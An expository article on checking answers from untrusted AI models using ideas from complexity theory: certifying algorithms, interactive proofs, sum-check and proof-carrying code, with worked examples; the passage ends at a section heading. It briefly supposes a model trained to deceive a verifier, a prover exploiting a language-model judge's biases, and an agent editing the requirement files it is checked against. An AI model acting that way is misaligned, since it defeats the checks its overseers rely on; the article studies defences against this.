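# Lessons from interactive proofs and proof-carrying code for verifying untrusted AI outputs

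## What it means to check an answer from an untrusted source

In computer science, verifying an untrusted computation means deciding, without redoing the work, whether to accept an answer from a source that may be faulty or dishonest. The source, called the prover, supplies the answer and any evidence for it. The verifier reads both and accepts or rejects the answer. Since the 1980s, theorists have worked out what a verifier with modest resources can establish about the output of a far more powerful prover. They had mathematics and rented computers in mind, but an AI model fits the role of prover just as well.

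Suppose a small delivery company asks an AI model for a program that plans routes, the lowest possible fuel cost for next week, and advice on whether to lease more vans. Nobody at the company could have written the program, computed the cost or gathered the knowledge behind the advice, but the company still has to decide which of the model's answers to use.

People who rent computing power have long faced a similar decision. In their survey *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg explain why the usual remedies are weak. Running the same job on several machines helps only if the machines fail independently, which is doubtful when they share hardware and software. Auditing a small sample of answers catches errors only if errors are fairly common. Both objections carry over to AI models, since two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake and a spot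 check can miss a rare one. In the alternative they survey, the prover returns a proof along with its result, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. The verifier then needs few assumptions about what kinds of fault can occur.

### Why checking can cost less than solving

A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. A person given the answer "83 and 97" needs one multiplication to confirm it. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Online encryption depends on this difference, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, because large numbers are hard to factor, while anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying.

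The class NP captures this pattern for yes-or-no questions. Write L for the set of inputs whose correct answer is yes. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the standard definition: L is in NP if there are a polynomial q and a polynomial-time algorithm V such that

x ∈ L ⇔ there is a w of length at most q(|x|) for which V(x, w) = 1.

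Here |x| is the length of the input, and "polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The extra string w is called a witness, or certificate. For the question "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?", 83 is a witness. If the answer is no, the verifier rejects every w. An NP proof is therefore a single message from prover to verifier, with no chance that the verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a valid witness.

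The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer, not just check, in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, but the question was still open in December 2026, so nobody has proved that factoring, or any other problem in NP, is outside P. Even without such a proof, checking an answer saves a verifier work if it takes less computation than the best method the verifier has for finding the answer.

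NP falls short of what the delivery company wants in two ways. First, it is one-sided. A route plan that burns 900 litres is good evidence that 900 litres is achievable, but there may be no comparably short evidence that every other plan burns more. Second, many everyday computations have no obvious witness other than a full log of the run, which takes as long to read as the run took to perform. Walfish and Blumberg point out that randomness gets around this second problem, letting the verifier do far less work than an NP check would require. An early example is Freivalds' 1977 test for the product of two n × n matrices, which Thaler (2022) uses to introduce the subject in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. The test takes about n² steps, while the fastest known multiplication method takes about n^2.37, but it has a small probability of accepting a wrong product.

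### Completeness and soundness

When checking involves chance, the verifier needs to know exactly what it can rely on. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two guarantees for a task in which each input x has one correct output F(x). The verifier V receives x and a claimed output y, exchanges messages with a prover P, and then accepts or rejects y.

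- **Completeness:** there is a prover P* such that, for every input x, V accepts F(x) with probability 1 when it interacts with P*.
- **Soundness:** for every prover P, every input x and every output y ≠ F(x), V accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. The probabilities come from random choices made during the check, chiefly the verifier's own, and not from any assumption about which inputs are typical. Thaler's looser definition allows either guarantee to fail with probability up to 1/3, because repeating the check can reduce both errors.

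A benchmark score is an average over a collection of questions, whereas soundness covers every input and every prover, including a model trained specifically to deceive the verifier. Amit and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and receives the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but Bob can't tell from that score whether 42 is correct. The score also describes one model on one kind of question, so it may no longer hold if the developer retrains the model or Bob asks more unusual questions. Similarly, a tester may find that a verifier has a very low false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers from a given source that it accepts. The verifier's soundness error may still be close to 1 if some other prover could find the wrong answers that pass.

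Completeness means that some prover can get every correct answer accepted, but the model being used may not be that prover, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 test cases in which a valid proof always exists and a fixed program does the checking. Over three runs, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed on average 62 and about 41 cases, respectively. In several failed cases, the model had found the right method but mishandled the protocol or ran out of time.

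The probability that an accepted answer is wrong differs from the soundness error, s, because it also depends on how often the prover errs. If a model gets 100 out of 1,000 answers right, a verifier with s = 1/3 that accepts all the right ones could also accept, on average, 300 of the 900 wrong ones. Three in four accepted answers would then be wrong. With s at one in a million, the expected number of wrong answers accepted is below 0.001.

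Some protocols, called argument systems, have to be sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, rather than against every prover. Cheating in such a system would usually require breaking a cryptographic code. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this weaker guarantee computational soundness, as opposed to the statistical soundness of a true interactive proof, and notes that a cheating prover's chance of success then depends on how long it can compute.

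### Repeating a check

A verifier can reduce the soundness error by repeating the check. If one run has soundness error s, and the verifier runs it k times with independent random choices and accepts only if every run passes, the soundness error falls to s^k. With s = 1/2 and k = 20, that is about one in a million. Requiring every run to pass suits checks that never reject an honest prover. For checks that sometimes do, Thaler has the verifier follow the majority of the runs, which takes more runs to reach the same confidence.

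The guarantee from repeated runs depends on the independence condition, which requires that a wrong answer have at most probability s of passing the next run, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The prover may remember everything and change its strategy, but it must not be able to predict the next challenge before it has committed itself. Twenty runs that reuse the same coin flips provide no more evidence than one run. Similarly, passing the same published test suite twenty times shows only that a program passes that suite.

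The number of runs a verifier needs depends on how likely each run is to catch a wrong answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule by drawing one requirement at random from a complete list of J, such as "these two sessions do not share a speaker". If the schedule breaks any requirement, a draw catches it with probability at least 1/J. For J = 50, bringing the soundness error below 1% this way takes 228 draws, whereas the organiser could check the entire list in 50 steps. Random sampling saves work only when a wrong answer has to be wrong in many places. Much of the theory consists of ways to rewrite an answer so that any error shows up in many places.

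### Four kinds of evidence

Computer science has developed four main traditions for supplying evidence that a verifier can check with little computation. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer. For example, anyone can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks the prover random questions, and a prover defending a false claim eventually contradicts itself. A probabilistically checkable proof is written in a redundant format so that the verifier can read only a sample of it. Thaler compares the reader of such a proof to a lazy journal referee who inspects a few words and can still be confident in the whole. Proof-carrying code attaches a formal proof that the program obeys rules published by whoever is going to run it.

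All four assume a verifier that carries out its instructions exactly. Amit and colleagues call this verifier the "anchor of trust", a simple, efficient algorithm that a person wrote and analysed and that runs in a trustworthy place. Lean, which checks mathematical proofs step by step, and Dafny, which checks programs against their stated properties, both serve as verifiers for AI models today.

No such algorithm exists for the paragraph of advice about vans, and the verifier is likely to be a person. People make mistakes even on checks they understand. Zhang and colleagues model this with a number c, a lower bound on the chance that the person carries out a given check correctly. A check with soundness error s then accepts a false claim with probability at most 1 − c(1 − s). In the earlier case of 20 checks with s = 1/2, if the person is right 95% of the time, the bound on accepting a false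 claim rises from about one in a million to about 2.5 in a million, which hardly matters. The bigger problem is that true claims may be rejected. If one failed check means rejection, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, even when the prover answers every question perfectly. Adding checks lowers this chance further, even as it reduces the risk of accepting a false claim. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as careful on the twentieth check as on the first, whatever the model has said in between.

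The remaining option is to use a trained model as the checker. It can read advice, code and proofs alike, but nobody has proved how large its soundness error is, and developers know only how it performs on average. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges agreed well with people overall but favoured answers because of their position, their length or the fact that the judge had written them. A prover could exploit any of these biases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which paired one language model as prover with another as verifier, found that the verdicts stopped being useful near the limit of the verifier's knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. Repeating the check helps little, because a model that misses a flaw once tends to miss it again, so the s^k rule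 no longer applies.

### What the check establishes

Even a perfect verifier checks only the property it was built to check, and the delivery company has at least three to consider: whether the answer is right, whether it is safe to use, and whether the provider actually ran the computation it described. Any one of these can easily hold without the others. A route planner can return excellent routes while copying the customer list to a stranger's server. A planner that always returns an empty route is harmless but useless. A provider can run the exact model it advertised on the exact question the company asked and still deliver a wrong fuel cost.

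Cryptographic proofs of inference address only the last question. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines one form of soundness for them, under which any adversary has only a small probability of getting the test to accept a record of a computation whose output matches that of a different model. This protects a customer who has paid for a large model from receiving a small model's output, but the output they receive may still be false.

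To judge an answer, the verifier needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as correct or safe. Walfish and Blumberg see an advantage in specifying correct behaviour, because the verifier can then reject everything else without listing the ways a prover might fail. A spam filter, by contrast, has to rely on guesses about what bad messages look like. But any gap in the specification becomes a gap in the guarantee. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it.

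The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to establish what it is supposed to. It includes the checking program, the machine that runs it, the source of random numbers if the check uses any, and the match between the specification and what people actually wanted. The arrangement is designed to keep the prover outside it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called it the year's most important result in the field so far. The proof came with some 73,000 lines of Lean, and Lean verified every step. But as the Chinese outlet 新智元 observed in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Lean cannot check whether the theorem written in its language is the one stated in the paper, with the same definitions and no missing assumption. A person has to compare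 the two, which is far less work than checking 73,000 lines. That comparison is manageable for a theorem about matrices, but for the advice about vans, the company would first have to write down what good advice is.

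## Certifying algorithms: answers that come with a witness

Given an input x, a certifying algorithm produces an output y and a witness w, and a checker reads all three before accepting or rejecting y. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports more than a hundred such algorithms, including ones for the problems usually taught in a first algorithms course. Most of the checkers use no randomness, and such a checker has zero soundness error if it works correctly.

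Write ψ(x, y) for the specification, the statement that y is a correct output for x. The checker evaluates a witness predicate W, a yes-or-no test on x, y and w with the property that

if W(x, y, w) holds, then ψ(x, y) holds.

McConnell and colleagues add two requirements, which they deliberately leave informal. The test must be easy to carry out, and the proof that passing it implies ψ must be easy to follow. The second requirement is there because the user should be able to see why w proves y, not just that a program printed "accept".

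Without these requirements, almost anything would count as a witness. A full log of a program's run is easy to check step by step, but it shows only what the program did, and the user would still have to know that the program is correct. W could also be ψ itself, with an empty witness. That needs no explanation, but it leaves the checker to solve the original problem. The user does not, however, have to understand how the algorithm found the witness or why every input has one, which are often the hard parts.

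### Two small examples

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division: 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3·54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36 exactly. Working back through these equations gives

4·252 − 5·198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The extended Euclidean algorithm returns the multipliers 4 and −5 as a witness that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides 4·252 − 5·198, so none can be larger than 18.

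Suppose a faulty program returned 9 instead. Since 9 divides both numbers, it would pass the first test. To pass the second, the program would need to supply whole numbers a and b with 252a + 198b = 9. But 252 and 198 are even, so 252a + 198b is always even and cannot equal 9. Even a prover with unlimited computing power could not produce a witness for 9.

In the second example, the delivery company wants to know whether it can split its drivers into two shifts when certain pairs refuse to work together. If we draw drivers as points and conflicts as lines between them, this is the question of whether the graph is bipartite. The witness for a yes is the two lists of names, and the witness for a no is a cycle of conflicts with an odd number of drivers. Say Ana won't work with Ben, nor Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Eve, or Eve with Ana. If Ana takes the morning, Ben must take the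 evening, Carla the morning, Dev the evening and Eve the morning, which puts Eve on the same shift as Ana.

An algorithm can find either witness by placing one driver in the morning, everyone in conflict with that driver in the evening, and so on, while recording which placement forced which. If two drivers in conflict land in the same shift, tracing their placements back yields the odd cycle. A theorem shows that every graph without a valid split contains such a cycle, but the manager doesn't need to know the theorem to read the answer.

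Here a "no" answer has a witness as short as the one for "yes", which the definition of NP does not guarantee. McConnell and colleagues considered requiring every witness to be short and quick to check, but decided against it because that would have excluded many hard problems for which long witnesses have proved useful.

### Proving that nothing better exists

A route plan does not by itself show that every other plan burns more fuel. For a large family of problems, linear programming provides a witness for such claims.

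Suppose a van can carry at most 10 crates and 15 units of weight. A large crate weighs 2 units and earns €3, and a small one weighs 1 unit and earns €2. A model proposes five of each, for €25. Write a and b for the numbers of large and small crates, and add the two limits together:

(a + b) + (2a + b) ≤ 10 + 15, so 3a + 2b ≤ 25.

The left-hand side of the result is what a load earns, so no load can earn more than €25. The witness is the pair of multipliers, here 1 and 1, applied to the limits.

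In general, a linear program asks for the x ≥ 0 that maximises cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b. The witness is a list of multipliers u ≥ 0, one for each limit, with uᵀA ≥ cᵀ. For every permitted x,

cᵀx ≤ uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb.

If uᵀb equals the value of the proposed plan, that plan is optimal. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that matching multipliers exist whenever both programs have a feasible solution, but the checker does not rely on it. Fast solvers work with rounded numbers, so their two values may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a fix in which the solver reports only which variables and limits determine the solution, and the checker recomputes both sides in exact fractions.

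Route planning is harder, because a van either takes a road or doesn't, and the best multipliers may give a bound that no real route attains. Solvers then split the problem into cases, such as whether a given road is used or not, and prove a bound for each. The complete list of cases and bounds is a witness for the whole problem. According to McConnell and colleagues, Applegate and colleagues certified an optimal tour through 85,900 cities this way. So the delivery company's claim about the lowest possible fuel cost can have a witness, but the number of cases and the length of the proof may grow enormously.

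### The bug in LEDA

The case for certifying algorithms as a general practice came from a bug in LEDA, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's software library. Since 1991, LEDA had included a planarity test, which decides whether a graph (a network of points and lines) can be drawn without lines crossing. The algorithm, by Hopcroft and Tarjan, was well known to be correct, and the developers had tested their implementation on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The developers took some days to find the bug.

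The program already returned an embedding, in effect a drawing, with each "yes", but nothing a user could inspect with each "no". Mehlhorn and Näher rewrote it so that each "no" comes with a piece of the network that cannot be drawn without lines crossing. By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar network contains one of two such pieces, possibly with extra points along its lines. One consists of five points, each joined to the other four. By Euler's formula, a drawing of its 10 lines without crossings would have 7 regions. Each region needs at least three sides, so 7 regions need at least 21, but each line can serve as a side at most twice, so 10 lines provide at most 20.

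The first certifying version, in 1994, was much slower than the original on large graphs, and one as fast as the original took longer to develop. In the finished library, the planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its two checkers have 35 and 95.

Even a short checker can be wrong. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, discuss LEDA's checker for the problem of forming as many pairs as possible from a list of allowed pairs, using nobody twice. An earlier published version of the checker didn't test whether the proposed pairs overlapped, so it could have accepted a wrong answer from a faulty or dishonest prover. Alkassar and colleagues rewrote the checker in C and formally proved that it performs the right tests and that those tests imply the answer is optimal. Doing the same for the algorithm that finds the pairs would have been far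 more work.

### How far certification can go

Most algorithms assume something about their input. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a list it assumes is sorted. If it doesn't find the number, the witness is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. This pair proves that either the number is absent or the list was not sorted, but not which. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *strongly certifying* if it always halts and its witness proves which is true. A *weakly certifying* algorithm may not prove which, and may run forever on an input that breaks the assumption.

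Any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made weakly certifying with at most a constant-factor slowdown. The witness has three parts: the program's text, the correctness proof, and a log of the run. The log alone would not be enough, because without the proof the user has no reason to trust the program. McConnell and colleagues admit that the construction is of little practical use, since people turn to certifying algorithms mainly when a formal proof is out of reach. It does show that a witness always exists in principle, but strong certification has no such guarantee. For example, no algorithm can strongly certify the task of running any program that is promised to halt and reporting its output, because it would have to recognise the programs that break the promise, which would mean solving the halting problem.

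Monte Carlo algorithms are difficult to certify for a different reason. A Monte Carlo algorithm runs for a limited time and gives the right answer with a probability of, say, 3/4. Suppose it also returned a valid witness with that probability, and a deterministic checker could test the witness as quickly as the algorithm runs. A user could then rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted, which would take 4/3 runs on average, and would never receive a wrong answer. Certifying a Monte Carlo algorithm is therefore at least as hard as finding an equally fast algorithm that makes no errors, and for some problems nobody has found one. A language model can also supply the candidates in this loop, but it has no guaranteed success rate, so the loop may never end.

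### Checking without a witness

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes checkers for unmodified programs whose output includes no witness. The checker treats the program as a black box and may run it on other inputs it chooses. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

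Related work uses the same access to repair answers as well as check them. To add x and y with an adder that sometimes fails, the method picks a random number r, uses the adder to compute x + r and y − r, and then uses it again to add the two results. Even if the adder always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly, this method won't fail every time. This reasoning assumes that the program's answer to a given input is fixed in advance. A language model that retains the earlier questions could adjust its later answers to match, so a checker for it needs a stronger guarantee.

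Freivalds' test checks matrix products without a witness or further access to the program. It tests whether AB = C for matrices with entries 0 or 1, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The checker picks a random column vector x of zeros and ones, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and accepts if they agree. This saves computation because the checker never multiplies A by B.

If C is wrong in a single entry, in column j, the two results differ exactly when the jth entry of x is 1, which happens half the time. If C has more errors, some row of AB − C still contains a 1. When every entry of x except the one in that position is fixed, exactly one of the remaining entry's two possible values makes the results differ in that row. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. McConnell and colleagues accept checks of this kind as randomised certification, but they object to Blum and Kannan's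 definition because it allows any polynomial-time program as a checker, and a complicated checker is as likely to contain bugs as the program it checks.

### Proofs that a puzzle has no solution

Certification has had its largest success with SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula hold. As a witness, the solver has to give either values that work or a proof that none exist.

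A small case shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has a, b and c all the same colour, where a and b may be equal. Let 1 be red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. That forces 3 to be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So two colours are enough for the numbers 1 to 4 but not for 1 to 5.

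*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled the same question for five colours. A computer can find a valid colouring of 1 to 160 in under a minute, but the proof that none exists for 1 to 161 occupies more than two petabytes. The proof is a long list of added constraints, each of which must pass a simple test showing that it could not have turned a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. Nothing can satisfy the last constraint, so the original formula had no solution. Checking the proof took about 36 years of processor time, compared with over 14 for the search, but here the extra work made the trusted base smaller. The result no longer depended on Heule's optimised solver being correct, because a formally verified checker had gone through every step.

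An earlier proof concerned colouring whole numbers with two colours so that no solution to a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. It took up over 200 terabytes, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team reconstructed the proof in a more detailed format, which took up 389 terabytes and passed a formally verified checker. The paper adds that the result depends on the formula correctly expressing the problem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) concludes that nobody can formally guarantee this.

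Other kinds of solver have proved harder to certify. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, by Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, reports on a June 2025 seminar about the problem. Even the best solvers for scheduling and optimisation sometimes return plans that violate the constraints, or wrongly report that a plan is optimal. They also use richer reasoning than SAT solvers, so their proofs need either a more complicated format, which makes the checker harder to trust, or a simple format that makes the proofs very long. McConnell and colleagues had argued that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks, but the seminar's participants thought that demanding a witness from every algorithm would go too far.

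### Which AI answers have witnesses

Constructions are the easiest case for an AI model. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026) worked on a variant of Heule's problem in which a and b must differ. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short function that ranked the five groups for each new number, while a fixed program placed the numbers and rejected any placement that broke the rule. The best function divided the numbers 1 to 195 into five valid groups, which anyone can confirm by checking 9,409 pairs.

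The team did not fully preserve the model, random seed and settings behind the winning run, so nobody can recreate the discovery. The five lists still prove the result, though not that it is new, and other researchers had already reached 196 in 2012. Vicenzi and colleagues then reached 207 using a SAT solver guided by hints from an earlier solution by Fred Rowley. They would also need a proof that 208 is impossible to establish that 207 is the maximum.

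A counterexample is also a witness, since one case that breaks a general claim refutes it. A timetable that meets all the listed requirements is itself a witness that they can be met, and a claimed optimum can come with multipliers or a list of cases as a witness. Researchers have trained a small transformer to return the multipliers for greatest common divisors.

A model can also supply the missing idea in a proof about a program. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) gives the example of a loop that adds up at most 255 numbers, none larger than 255. The claim is that the total never exceeds 65,025. A useful hint is that after i additions the total is at most 255·i. A separate tool can confirm that this holds at the start, that each addition preserves it, and that it implies the claim. Beyer notes that AI may propose such hints freely, because a wrong guess fails the check.

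In all these cases, the checker must work from its own copy of the question because, as McConnell and colleagues point out, a program could tamper with its input. An AI agent that can edit files could change a list of scheduling requirements, by accident or otherwise, so the company should keep the original where the agent cannot write to it.

Forecasts, advice and summaries lack witnesses for different reasons. A forecast such as "fuel will cost more in March" has a clear specification, but the evidence needed to check it won't exist until March. The advice about vans still lacks a specification. A summary falls between the two, because a program can confirm that each quotation in it appears in the source, but not that the summary kept what mattered. Certificates for prose have to work around that limitation.

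Whether a witness can prove that a text lacks something depends on how precisely the question defines that thing. Suppose a model outputs the claim that the phrase "automatic renewal" appears nowhere in a van lease. A complete witness for this claim gives, for every position in the text, one letter at which the phrase and the lease differ. If the claim is instead that no clause would renew the lease automatically, this witness does not prove it, because such a clause could be written in other words.

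## Interactive proofs: checking by random questions

Many claims that something does not exist have no known short witness. An interactive proof can establish some of these claims by letting the verifier question the prover. The questions depend on coin flips, and the prover must answer each one before seeing the next. The verifier runs in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) set out this model, and László Babai independently proposed a closely related one in the mid-1980s.

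The method needs both randomness and interaction. If the verifier flips no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as a single message, which is just an NP witness. Randomness without interaction can speed up checking. For example, Freivalds' test for matrix products is faster than any known deterministic check. But as Thaler explains, most researchers believe that a single message checked with coin flips can prove nothing beyond NP.

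### Telling two networks apart

Two networks are isomorphic if some renaming of the points turns one into the other, and that renaming is a witness. A network of six points whose lines form a hexagon is not isomorphic to one whose lines form two separate triangles, even though both have six lines and every point lies on two of them. A prover could show this by going through all 720 renamings, but for networks of 100 points there are about 10^158.

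Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof for this claim, for which no short witness was known:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two networks, renames its points at random and sends the result.
2. The prover names the network that the verifier picked.
3. The verifier compares this answer with the coin.

If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one it has received. In the small example, it follows the lines from any point and sees whether it returns after three steps or six. If the networks are isomorphic, every shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, so no prover can do better than guess. With m copies and a separate coin flip for each, a prover defending a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−m, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 copies.

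The test works only if the result of the coin toss stays hidden from the prover. A prover that sees it can answer correctly every time, even when the networks are isomorphic. The result could also leak indirectly, for example if the verifier's program takes longer to shuffle one network than the other. As long as the result stays hidden, the verifier does not have to trust the prover or know what program it runs. As Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff put it, the verifier only has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

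Babai's version seems to rule this protocol out, because the prover sees each coin as soon as the verifier flips it. Babai and Moran (1988) call the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, after a king who recognises his wizard's powers but does not trust him. Arthur may send only random strings. Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless proved that public coins can replace hidden ones in any interactive proof, with at most two extra messages.

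For networks, the replacement relies on counting renamed copies. Two non-isomorphic networks have twice as many copies between them as two isomorphic ones, provided that neither has symmetries. To test whether the set of copies is large, Arthur announces a random rule that few candidates satisfy, and Merlin must then produce a member of the set that satisfies it. Merlin is more likely to succeed if the set is large. Arthur can announce the rule openly because Merlin cannot change the set to suit it.

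### Turning logic into polynomials

The network protocol uses a special property of networks, namely that shuffling hides their origin. A more general method, called arithmetisation, turns a logical formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "y and z" becomes y·z, "y or z" becomes y + z − y·z, and "not y" becomes 1 − y. For example, "(x1 or x2) and not x3" becomes

(x1 + x2 − x1·x2)(1 − x3).

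The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all eight combinations of 0s and 1s is the number of combinations that make the formula true, which here is 3. A formula has no solution exactly when its sum is 0, so a method for proving sums can also prove that no solution exists.

The polynomial also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, which lets the verifier catch errors. A false table of a formula's values might be wrong in only one row out of billions, and a verifier who picks a row at random would almost certainly miss it. But two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d values. If the verifier picks a value at random from a set of many more than d values, the two polynomials will almost certainly differ there.

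The calculations take place in a finite field to keep the numbers small. The field of 101 elements consists of the numbers 0 to 100, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, you can divide by any number except 0, and two different polynomials of degree at most d still agree at no more than d values.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose the prover claims that C is the sum of g(x1, …, xv) over all 2^v ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The sum-check protocol tests this claim in v rounds, one for each variable.

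- **Round 1.** The prover sends a polynomial g1(X), which should equal the sum of g(X, x2, …, xv) over all 0/1 settings of the remaining variables. The verifier checks that its degree is not too high and that g1(0) + g1(1) = C. It then picks a random field element r1 and sends it to the prover.
- **Each later round j.** The first j − 1 variables now have the values r1, …, r(j−1). The prover sends a polynomial gj(X) for the next variable, and the verifier checks its degree and that gj(0) + gj(1) equals g(j−1)(r(j−1)). It then picks a random rj.
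- **The end.** The verifier computes g(r1, …, rv) itself and accepts if the result equals gv(rv).

Take g(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + x1 over the field of 101 elements. The values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3. An honest prover's first message is

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X = 3X.

The verifier checks that 3·0 + 3·1 = 3 and sends the challenge 5. At X = 5, the polynomial 3X equals 15, so the prover must show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15. It sends g(5, X) = 5X + 5, and the verifier confirms that 5 + 10 = 15. The next challenge is 7, where 5X + 5 equals 40. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 and accepts.

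Suppose instead that the prover claims the sum is 4. Its first message must be a polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it cannot send 3X. Say it sends 4X, which agrees with 3X only at X = 0. At the challenge 5, 4X gives 20 instead of 15, so the prover has to defend a new false claim. The values of the true polynomial, 5X + 5, at 0 and 1 add up to 15, so the prover has to send something else, say 10X + 5. At the challenge 7, this gives 75, but the verifier computes g(5, 7) = 40 and rejects.

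The prover can escape only if a challenge falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so this happens with probability at most 1/101 in each round. Over both rounds, the false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, Thaler shows that the soundness error is at most

v·d / |F|,

where d is the highest degree in any one variable and |F| is the number of elements in the field. Practical systems use fields with at least 2^128 elements. With 100 variables and degree 3, the bound is then below one in 10^36.

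The limit on the degree is essential. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 1 at X = 0 and agrees with 3X everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and it would pass the first challenge with probability 100/101.

Computing the sum directly takes 2^v evaluations of g, whereas the verifier needs only one, plus a short check in each round. For 50 variables, that is one evaluation instead of about 10^15. The prover still has to compute the full sum. Unlike the network protocol, sum-check has no hidden coins. The verifier reveals each challenge, but only after the prover has sent the polynomial that the challenge will test.

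### What IP = PSPACE promises

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) reports that until late 1989, theorists generally believed IP was not much larger than NP. Three results changed that view within a month. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, Noam Nisan found a way for several provers to prove the value of a matrix's permanent on 27 November 1989. On 13 December, Nisan and three colleagues showed how to do it with one prover, and on 26 December Adi Shamir determined exactly which questions are in IP.

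The permanent counts, for example, the ways to give each of N drivers a different van when each driver can drive only some of the vans. Lund and colleagues break a claim about N drivers into up to N smaller claims, one for each van the first driver could take. The verifier then merges these claims two at a time. To merge the claims for tables C and D, the prover sends a polynomial in x that should equal the permanent of C + x(D − C). The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 match the prover's earlier claims for C and D, then picks a random x, which leaves a single claim to test. If either of the two claims was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too. For 10 drivers, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong count at the end of the whole protocol is below 1 in 3,600.

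Shamir's *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) extends this approach to every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, includes deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The proofs use only public coins, and the verifier always accepts an honest prover. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the highest chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. It does this by going through all possible conversations one at a time, taking the best choice at each of the prover's turns and averaging over the verifier's coins.

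The theorem does not limit how hard the honest prover must work. For a formula of size S with n variables, Thaler's version of the protocol takes the verifier about S steps and the prover up to about S²·2^n. Heule's solver needed about 14 years of processor time to prove that five colours are not enough for the numbers 1 to 161, and the proof took up two petabytes. Written with one variable for each pairing of a number and a colour, the problem has 805 variables, so a sum-check proof would be a short conversation. But a prover following the standard method would have to add up 2^805 terms, or more than 10^240. If an AI model cannot do this work, the verifier will reject its claim even when the claim is true.

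### Provers that do only ordinary work

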